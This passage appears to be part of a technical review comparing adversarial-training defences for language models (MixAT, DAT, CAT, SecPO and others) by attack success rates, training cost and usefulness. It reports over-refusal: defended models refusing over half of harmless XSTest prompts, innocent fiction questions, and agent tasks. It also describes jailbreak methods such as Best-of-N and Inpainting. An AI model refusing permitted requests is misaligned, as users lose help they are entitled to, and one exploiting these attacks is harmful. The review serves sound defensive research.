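| Llama3-8B | Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT + GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
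| Llama3-8B | Diffusion-only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT + GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

DAT's ensemble ASR is less than half of MixAT's on Llama3 (36% against 77%) and about a quarter on Qwen (18% against 75%). The choice of requests can't explain gaps this large. On Llama3, the 95% intervals are 27% to 46% for DAT and 68% to 85% for MixAT.

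For both MixAT models, the ensemble ASR is the same as the ASR for Inpainting, which uses a diffusion model to write prompts for a given harmful response. Inpainting therefore succeeded on every request that any of the other four attacks did. Against each DAT model, the other four attacks together succeeded on four requests where Inpainting failed.

### Two components and four models

DAT trains on generated prompts and also attacks their embeddings. To separate their effects, Hu and colleagues trained a Llama3 model on the generated prompts without the continuous attack. This model, listed in the Diffusion-only row, forms a two-by-two design with the undefended model, CAT and DAT. The next table shows the two attacks on which the four models differ most.

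| | No continuous attack | Continuous attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No generated prompts** | Undefended: Best-of-N 99%, Inpainting 98% | CAT: Best-of-N 0%, Inpainting 88% |
| **Generated prompts** | Diffusion-only: Best-of-N 88%, Inpainting 23% | DAT: Best-of-N 0%, Inpainting 32% |

CAT alone and the Diffusion-only model each have an ensemble ASR of 88%. CAT stops Best-of-N completely but hardly affects Inpainting, while the Diffusion-only model stops most Inpainting attacks but hardly any Best-of-N attacks. Using both components lowers the ensemble ASR to 36%.

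This fits how the two attacks work. Best-of-N scrambles spelling and capitalisation, which turns a familiar request into an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. Training on shifted embeddings apparently makes the model robust to such changes. Inpainting produces fairly natural text that elicits the harmful response through a different prompt, and training with small searches around HarmBench's own requests doesn't make the model robust to it. PAP-AT and CAT had similarly opposite weaknesses in the MixAT experiments.

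The components also seem to work almost independently. Adding the continuous attack to the generated prompts did not help against Inpainting, whose success rate went from 23% to 32%, a rise that could easily be chance. So DAT's resistance to Inpainting comes from its prompts, and its resistance to Best-of-N from its continuous attack. For PAIR, each component alone lowered the success rate from 30% to 13%, and both together to 8%.

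The undefended model is not quite the right control, because it had no extra refusal training, whereas the Diffusion-only model trained on 1,600 prompts paired with refusals. A better control would train on HarmBench's plain requests with the same refusals and no attack. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the generated wording and how much from the extra refusal training. Xhonneux and colleagues ran such a control for CAT and found that it made almost no difference to GCG's success rate. But ordinary refusal training might explain why the plain request's success rate fell from 33% to 4% in the Diffusion-only model.

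### Where DAT's lead comes from

Hu and colleagues don't report an ensemble ASR without Inpainting, but it must lie between the highest of the other four attacks' rates and the sum of all four. The table gives these limits in percent.

| Training | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 to 100 | 98 to 100 |
| Circuit breakers | 56 to 81 | – |
| LAT | 15 to 25 | – |
| CAT | 13 to 17 | 14 to 34 |
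| DAT | 8 to 18 | 5 to 8 |
| MixAT + GCG | 4 to 10 | 5 to 7 |

DAT's lead over MixAT comes entirely from Inpainting, the attack that also generated DAT's training prompts. Without that attack, DAT has no visible advantage over MixAT on either model. On Llama3, MixAT is probably slightly ahead, and DAT might not even be ahead of CAT.

DAT's training and this test share a judge as well as a generator. The 16 training prompts for each behaviour were chosen partly with StrongREJECT's judge, which also determines whether an attack succeeds in the test. If the judge tends to misclassify some kinds of harmless answer as harmful, DAT, unlike MixAT, has trained on prompts that draw such answers. StrongREJECT's and HarmBench's judges also disagreed more about MixAT under Inpainting than under any other attack.

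MixAT has a similar advantage on GCG, since GCG strings made up a tenth of its seeds. But it gains little from this, because DAT and CAT do about as well on GCG.

Neither method trained on prompts from the remaining attacks, which are PAIR, Best-of-N and the plain request. Together, these attacks succeeded on 3 to 6 of the 100 requests against MixAT on Llama3 and on 8 to 10 against DAT. On Qwen, they succeeded on 2 against MixAT and 2 or 3 against DAT. These numbers are too small to rank the methods.

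The differences are small partly because the attacks were too weak to separate two well-defended models. PAIR ran a single search of 20 rounds for each request and succeeded on only 30% of requests against the undefended Llama3, compared with 67.5% in *MIXAT*. The suite also leaves out TAP, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks, all of which *MIXAT* used. Nobody seems to have published DAT's results against those attacks.

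### The case for counting Inpainting

The Inpainting result still matters because an attacker can run Inpainting against any model without access to its weights. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* calls it "nearly free" as a baseline for new attacks. A model that fails on three quarters of requests under such an attack has a serious weakness, regardless of what the other model was trained on.

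The weakness shows up in more than one test. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Inpainting succeeded on 88% of requests against MixAT on Llama3. The exact rates vary by source. For the LAT model, the rate is 91% in the survey, 98% in the current version of the Inpainting paper, and 94% in Hu and colleagues' measurements. Differences of around ten points are small next to the 45 points between MixAT and DAT. However, the tests are not independent, because Lüdke, Günnemann and Schwinn co-wrote both the Inpainting paper and the DAT paper.

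Hu and colleagues have two replies to the worry that DAT only learned to pass its own test. One is that Inpainting prompts transfer between models, which suggests that they exploit something common in ordinary text and not a quirk of one model. This is a good reason to care about the attack, but it is weaker evidence that DAT would resist natural prompts from another source, because prompts can work on many models and still share a style that DAT has learned to recognise.

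Their other reply is that the training requests come from HarmBench and the test requests from JailbreakBench. This rules out simple memorisation of the test set, as long as the two don't overlap much. Some JailbreakBench requests come from earlier collections, including HarmBench, so near-duplicates are possible, and Hu and colleagues don't say whether they looked for any. MixAT and CAT were also trained on HarmBench requests, so on most attacks an overlap would help all three methods about equally. On inpainting it would help DAT more, because the diffusion model will generate similar prompts for closely matching training and test requests, and only DAT has been trained on prompts of that kind.

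The PAIR results are the best evidence that the generated prompts teach something general. PAIR's prompts do not come from LLaDA, yet PAIR's success rate fell from 30% to 13% with the Diffusion-only model, which was trained without any continuous attack. On Qwen, PAIR succeeded 14% of the time against CAT and never against DAT. Both comparisons favour DAT, but neither isolates the effect of the generated prompts, because the Diffusion-only model lacks a proper control and the Qwen models differ in other settings.

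DAT's tests don't include past-tense or translated requests. Low attack success rates on those would be much stronger evidence that the distribution gap is closed than a low rate on Inpainting.

### How much harder DAT makes the attack

The gap between 77% and 32% also depends on how many prompts the attacker tries. Assume again that every request is equally vulnerable and that each prompt works independently with probability $\alpha$. The number of prompts needed against DAT, relative to MixAT, is then

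$$\frac{\log(1-\alpha_{\text{MixAT}})}{\log(1-\alpha_{\text{DAT}})}=\frac{\log 0.23}{\log 0.68}\approx 3.8$$

Under this simple model, an attacker would need about four times as many prompts to do as well against DAT as against MixAT on Llama3, and about nine times as many on Qwen. These figures are rough because real requests differ in how vulnerable they are.

If the prompts are independent samples, doubling their number can raise DAT's expected failure rate on Llama3 from 32% to at most $1-0.68^2\approx54\%$. This bound doesn't require the assumption of equal vulnerability. DAT slows the attack, which is valuable, but it hasn't removed the prompts that work.

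### How fair the comparison is

Hu and colleagues seem to have run the downloaded MixAT models without a trivial error, such as a wrong chat template, because the models behaved much as they had in their own paper. On Llama3, *MIXAT* reports success rates of 2.5% for GCG, 7.5% for PAIR and zero for the plain request, and Hu and colleagues measured 4%, 3% and 1%. The Qwen figures agree about as well. The MixAT and DAT models compared on Llama3 also answer nearly the same share of XSTest's harmless requests, so DAT's advantage there doesn't come from refusing more.

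DAT still had some advantages. Hu and colleagues could tune their own models, and chose which ones to evaluate in full using proxy tests that required less compute. They evaluated MixAT using the one released model for each base model. If the proxy tests resembled the final test, this selection would favour DAT and CAT.

MixAT and DAT differ more in how they train around the seeds. MixAT uses CAT's original recipe, while DAT has a far larger radius, a longer search, no loss cut-offs and a KL penalty. These changes may matter a lot. In *MIXAT*, the original CAT recipe did not reduce PAIR's success rate on Llama3 (70%, compared with 67.5% without a defence), whereas Hu and colleagues' version of CAT cut it from 30% to 13%. Their PAIR attack was weaker, which complicates the comparison, but MixAT might well improve with the newer recipe.

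The newer recipe can't account for most of DAT's lead on Inpainting, though, because CAT also used it and still failed on 88% of requests on Llama3 and 92% on Qwen. MixAT did somewhat better than CAT on both models despite using the older recipe, so its paraphrases probably gave some protection, but far less than DAT's prompts did.

Even CAT and DAT don't have the same settings. Hu and colleagues say that they aligned the optimiser settings and the number of parameter updates, but their appendix lists differences:

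| Setting | Llama3, CAT | Llama3, DAT | Qwen, CAT | Qwen, DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Search steps | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight on original behaviour | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On Llama3, the larger weight on original behaviour should, if anything, make DAT less robust. On Qwen, DAT's longer search could have helped it, so the fall in PAIR's success rate from 14% to zero is hard to attribute to the prompts alone. None of these differences looks large enough to explain why Inpainting's success rate fell by 56 points on Llama3 and 78 on Qwen.

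### Why MixAT fails on Inpainting

Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails because it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG, which drift away from natural language. This explanation doesn't fit the seeds very well, since only a tenth are GCG strings and nearly half are PAP paraphrases.

A simpler explanation is that PAP starts from the request, which usually remains recognisable, while Inpainting starts from the harmful response and can produce text that overlaps very little with the original wording. PAIR also starts from the request, and it succeeded on at most 3% of requests against the MixAT models, though with far fewer attempts than Inpainting. MixAT's training seems to generalise fairly well to new paraphrases but badly to prompts that are not paraphrases.

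This explanation is more favorable to MixAT's design than Hu and colleagues' is. It implies that attacking embeddings around varied seeds is sound, but that MixAT's seeds were too similar. Replacing them with more varied ones would make MixAT very similar to DAT.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Later work has not settled how MixAT and DAT compare. Zhang and colleagues built on MixAT in May 2026 and tested on older models, but their baselines were CAT, CAPO and MixAT, not DAT. There seems to be no independent replication of DAT and no test of both methods on a newer base model.

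A fairly small experiment could show what DAT's lead consists of. It would need equal numbers of seeds and the same training around them:

1. For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, prepare 16 PAP paraphrases, 16 LLaDA prompts, and a mixture with eight of each. Add a condition with only the plain request.
2. Make two versions of the paraphrase and LLaDA sets. In one, choose the 16 at random. In the other, generate 1,000 candidates and keep the 16 that work best on the target model.
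3. Train on every set with DAT's continuous attack, the same loss and the same number of updates. Tune each model to the same compliance with harmless requests.
4. Test on requests with no near-duplicates in the training data. Report PAP and Inpainting separately, then use attacks that resemble neither, such as past-tense rewordings, translations, human-written jailbreaks and a trained attacker.

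The filtered sets matter because DAT picks its prompts from a large pool and MixAT doesn't. Without them, a comparison of the two methods' seeds would mix up the effect of the generator with that of the selection.

Each explanation then predicts a different result.

| Source of DAT's lead | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Better coverage of the population | LLaDA seeds also do better on the unfamiliar attacks |
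| Familiarity with LLaDA's prompts | LLaDA seeds do better on Inpainting only |
| Selection of effective prompts | Filtered paraphrases do about as well as filtered LLaDA prompts |
| The newer training recipe | Random paraphrases with this recipe come close to DAT |

With around 200 test requests, a comparison would detect a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20% about four times out of five. Repeated training runs would show how much of the difference is noise. The unfamiliar attacks would have to be stronger than the PAIR attack in the present comparison, or most of the models would again have failure rates close to zero.

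The existing results suggest that coverage and familiarity both matter. The Diffusion-only model's resistance to PAIR is hard to explain by familiarity with LLaDA's style. But if its coverage were much better than MixAT's, it would probably also lead outside Inpainting, and it does not. A mixture of paraphrases and LLaDA prompts may be the most useful condition in practice, since the two kinds of seed seem to protect against different prompts.

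## What robustness costs in computation and usefulness

Adversarial training uses the developer's computing time once, but it affects users whenever the model refuses a harmless request or gives a worse answer than before. MixAT and the methods most similar to it need little computing time. The loss of usefulness is more serious, and published measurements of it are inconsistent.

### Training time and price

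*MIXAT* has the most complete cost figures. The table shows its estimates for Zephyr-7B on two kinds of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the newer H200.

| Method | GPUs | Time | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | 2,000 | $192 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | 760 | $20 |
| PAP-AT | 2 A100 | 2 h 50 min | 300 | $8.90 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | 300 | $11.20 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | 300 | $10.60 |
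| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 100 | $8.30 |
| MixAT + GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | 300 | $80.20 |

The other rows imply prices of $1.50 per A100-hour and $5 per H200-hour, plus less than a dollar for paraphrases. At those prices, MixAT on A100s should cost about $12.20, so the $11.20 figure looks like an error.

MixAT is cheaper than CAT only because it trains for fewer steps. Each MixAT step takes about 0.80 minutes, compared with 0.53 for CAT. PAP-AT takes 0.57 minutes per step without any continuous attack, so much of MixAT's time probably goes into generating paraphrases and processing their longer text. CAT would also be cheaper with fewer steps, at about $8 for 300. Its ensemble attack success rate (ASR) on Zephyr was 75% with the short schedule and 67.5% with the full one.

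The choice of GPU can affect training cost more than the choice of method. Training Llama3-8B with MixAT cost $21.90 on three A100s and $8.30 on one H200, while LAT cost $7.10 on one H200.

Adding GCG seeds to MixAT multiplied training time by 7.7 on Zephyr and Llama3 and by 8.1 on Qwen2.5-14B. *MIXAT* gives the increase as eight times in one place and five in another, and the running times support eight. Only a tenth of the seeds are GCG strings, so a GCG seed must take around 70 times as long as an ordinary one, even though GCG ran for 100 steps in training, compared with 500 in testing.

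Testing can cost more than training. For each model, running GCG on all 240 HarmBench requests would take six days on one A100 and cost about $216 at the same price. That is roughly 18 times the cost of training Zephyr with MixAT, which helps explain why so many results are based on 40 requests.

### What DAT, WARDEN and SecPO add

DAT needs a lot of computation before training begins. LLaDA writes 1,000 candidate prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, the target model answers all 100,000 prompts, and a judge scores every answer. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Hu and colleagues name the types of GPU they used but give no running time or price.

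Generating answers to the 100,000 prompts would take roughly an hour and a half if the answers average 250 tokens and a GPU produces 5,000 tokens a second by handling many requests at once. The time LLaDA takes to generate the prompts is harder to estimate, because it fills in each one over several rounds. The preparation could well take longer than a whole MixAT run on an H200. A developer who trains several models can reuse the prompts, since they don't depend on the target model, but has to repeat the answering and judging for each model. DAT's training is also slower per prompt, with 20 or 40 search steps compared with MixAT's ten.

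WARDEN should add almost no computation to each training step, because it only reweights losses the trainer has already computed. Zhang and colleagues say it requires a comparable amount of computation to the methods they build on, but they give no timings for individual runs, only a total of at least 1,162 GPU-hours for all their experiments. Tuning probably adds more computation than the reweighting does. Their chosen radius ranges from 0.05 to 0.8 across models and methods, and each additional value a developer tries requires another training run and test.

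SecPO, the defence against prompt injection, is far more expensive. It makes 240 attack attempts on each of 19,157 training examples, or about 4.6 million in all. Chen and colleagues report that training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200s. At $5 per H200-hour, that is $1,440 before charges for the attacker and judge models. Those charges could exceed the GPU bill, since a tenth of a cent per judgement would add about $4,600.

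Later models can avoid most of this computation because Chen and colleagues released the optimised injections. Training Qwen3.6-27B on them took seven hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours instead of 288, even though the model is more than three times as large. The defence also raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90.

### Refusing harmless requests

Most of these papers use two sets of harmless requests. The Harmless set has 40 simple questions phrased like HarmBench's harmful ones. XSTest, which is harder, pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe prompts (*CourtGuard*, 2026). A model that reacts only to the words will refuse both. Compliance on XSTest is the share of its 250 safe prompts that the model answers.

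The table shows compliance in percent. Dékány et al. and Hu et al. each trained their own CAT models but used the same released versions of LAT and of MixAT with GCG seeds.

| Base model | Training | Harmless, *MIXAT* | XSTest, *MIXAT* | XSTest, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 100 | 98.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 65 | 48.4 | 46.4 |
| Llama3-8B | LAT | 100 | 63.6 | 44.4 |
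| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 85 | 40.0 | – |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT + GCG | 92.5 | 47.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | – | – | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100 | 99.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 92.5 | 52.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 90 | 40.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT + GCG | 87.5 | 46.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | – | – | 46.4 |

By either measure, MixAT and DAT refuse more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts. This over-refusal barely shows on the Harmless set, where MixAT on Qwen answers 90% of prompts, compared with 40% on XSTest. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a similar pattern for two defences that add text to the prompt. They refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but their refusal rates on XSTest were 8 and 16 percentage points higher than the undefended model's.

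The two papers report very different scores for the undefended models. Llama3 complies with 98% of XSTest prompts in one and 66% in the other. Hu and colleagues' scores are all multiples of 0.4 points, as expected with 250 prompts, so they probably used the same prompts as *MIXAT*. Compressing the model weights, which Dékány and colleagues do by default, did not change the undefended Zephyr's score.

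The most likely explanation is the scoring. Dékány and colleagues only checked whether the response was a refusal. Hu and colleagues say they followed the standard protocol but don't describe it. If they counted partial or evasive answers as failures, the undefended model would score much lower. A model trained to give one fixed refusal would score about the same either way, because its refusals are unmistakable. This fits MixAT with GCG seeds on Llama3, which scored 47.6% in one paper and 45.6% in the other.

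Because of this difference, the same released MixAT model loses 50 points of compliance in one paper and 20 in the other. Other papers use other variants of the test. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses only 50 XSTest prompts and detects refusals by searching for keywords.

Compliance also varies a lot between training runs. Three MixAT models that differed only in their random seed complied with 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest prompts, although all three had an ensemble ASR of 12.5%. DAT's 0.8-point lead over MixAT on Llama3 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and even its 7.6-point lead on Qwen could be due to chance. The large drops in compliance relative to the undefended models are too consistent for random variation to explain.

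The choice of seed prompts may also affect over-refusal. The Zephyr models trained only on paraphrases, PAP-AT and MixAT with $\alpha=1$, kept about 94% compliance, while nearly all those also trained on plain harmful requests scored between 41% and 74%. XSTest's prompts are short questions with alarming words, so they look more like plain harmful requests than long persuasive paraphrases. Training on plain harmful requests may teach the model to refuse anything that resembles them.

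An average can also hide which users are refused most often. *CHASE* (2026), which trains a model against attacks discovered by reinforcement learning, breaks down XSTest results by type of prompt. Its defended model answered more than 60% of prompts in the factual categories but refused more than 70% of those involving figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. *CHASE* presents this as a strength because jailbreaks often use fictional framings, but the model also refuses many innocent questions about fiction.

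### Knowledge, reasoning and quality of answers

Scores on multiple-choice tests usually change little. Llama3 trained with DAT scored within one point of the undefended model on MMLU and on both the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

DAT did worse on Qwen2.5-14B. Its score fell from 86.2% to 81.6% on ARC-Easy, from 61.9% to 58.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 78.9% to 77.3% on MMLU. The other two defended Qwen models in Hu and colleagues' comparison lost less. MixAT with GCG seeds lost nothing on either part of ARC and about one point on MMLU, and CAT lost at most about one point on each test. Hu and colleagues nevertheless call DAT's usefulness on Qwen "reasonable". DAT's longer search on Qwen may explain its larger losses, since CAT used half as many search steps.

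Multiple-choice tests can miss a lot of damage because the model only has to pick an option. R2D2 answered only 30% of the Harmless set but scored 56.1% on MMLU, almost the same as the undefended Zephyr. When Dékány and colleagues repeated the test with the model's normal chat format, R2D2's score dropped to 47.8%, while the undefended model's barely changed.

This matters for WARDEN because Zhang and colleagues average the scores from three multiple-choice tests and the Harmless set. Adding WARDEN with a re-solved $\lambda$ to CAPO on Zephyr halved the share of harmless requests the model answered, but the average fell only from 79% to 65%. With a learned $\lambda$, the model answered 55% of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that adversarial training can increase over-refusal, but they did not test WARDEN on XSTest, which would show the problem more clearly.

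MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores answers to open-ended questions, shows a much larger drop in usefulness for MixAT. The table gives scores out of 100 from *MIXAT*. The CAT and LAT scores are for models that Dékány and colleagues trained themselves.

| Base model | None | CAT | LAT | PAP-AT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 61.4 | 53.7 | 62.1 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 73.3 | 65.7 | 72.2 | 58.6 | 55.6 |
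| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.3 | 71.8 | 82.6 | 71.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.4 | 72.4 | – | 71.6 | 70.3 |

Three MixAT runs on Zephyr differed by only 1.5 points, so the losses of 15 to 23 points on the other models are too large to be noise. These losses are hard to reconcile with the claim in *MIXAT* that the method offers the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

Part of the drop in usefulness may come from the utility loss, the training term meant to prevent it. CAT, PAP-AT and MixAT train the model to reproduce answers from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and a strong model's own answers may be better than those. This LAT version uses a KL penalty and lost very little usefulness. But it also trained for fewer steps and was much less robust, so the comparison is only suggestive. DAT also uses a KL penalty and might avoid the problem, but Hu and colleagues report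 no MT-Bench scores.

SecPO shows that robustness to prompt injection doesn't always make a model visibly less useful. With SecPO, the average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following rose from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen3.6-27B. Every SecPO training example contains a legitimate request that the model should carry out, so the model doesn't learn to refuse as a general response. Other defences against prompt injection can still make models refuse too often. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the 60 harmless agent tasks in AgentDyn, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals.

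### Comparing defences at equal compliance

A developer can make almost any defence look more robust by making the model refuse more. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of harmful requests under attack and answers 90% of harmless ones. If it refuses a random half of all requests, these rates drop to 20% and 45%. The model looks twice as robust, but it is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

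A developer can draw a trade-off curve by training several versions of a model with different settings and plotting each version's robustness against its compliance. One training method is better than another if its models are more robust at the same level of compliance.

Hu and colleagues drew such a curve for Llama3 by varying the weight of the KL penalty and the number of search steps. They measured robustness to Inpainting and compliance on XSTest. DAT was more robust than the other methods at every level of compliance they compared. Even when its compliance was close to the original model's, it was about as robust as earlier forms of adversarial training.

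This is good evidence that DAT's resistance to Inpainting doesn't come from refusing more. But Inpainting also generated DAT's training prompts, so the result doesn't establish a better trade-off overall. The curve might look quite different with PAIR or human-written jailbreaks.

Random refusal is also a rough baseline for the ensemble ASR. If the undefended Llama3 refused enough requests at random to lower its XSTest compliance from 66.0% to DAT's 46.4%, its ensemble ASR would fall from 100% to about 70%. DAT's was 36%, but MixAT and CAT did worse than random refusal, at 77% and 88% with similar compliance. The comparison is harsh because random refusal would block the same share of ordinary requests, most of which these models still answer. The result also depends on Inpainting, without which MixAT's ensemble ASR would be at most 10%.

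Matching compliance is difficult when it can differ by 25 points between training runs. With MixAT, the developer could match it more easily by scaling the trained model's adapter until compliance reaches the chosen level. Scaling the adapter by different amounts would also produce a trade-off curve from the one released MixAT model, without further training.
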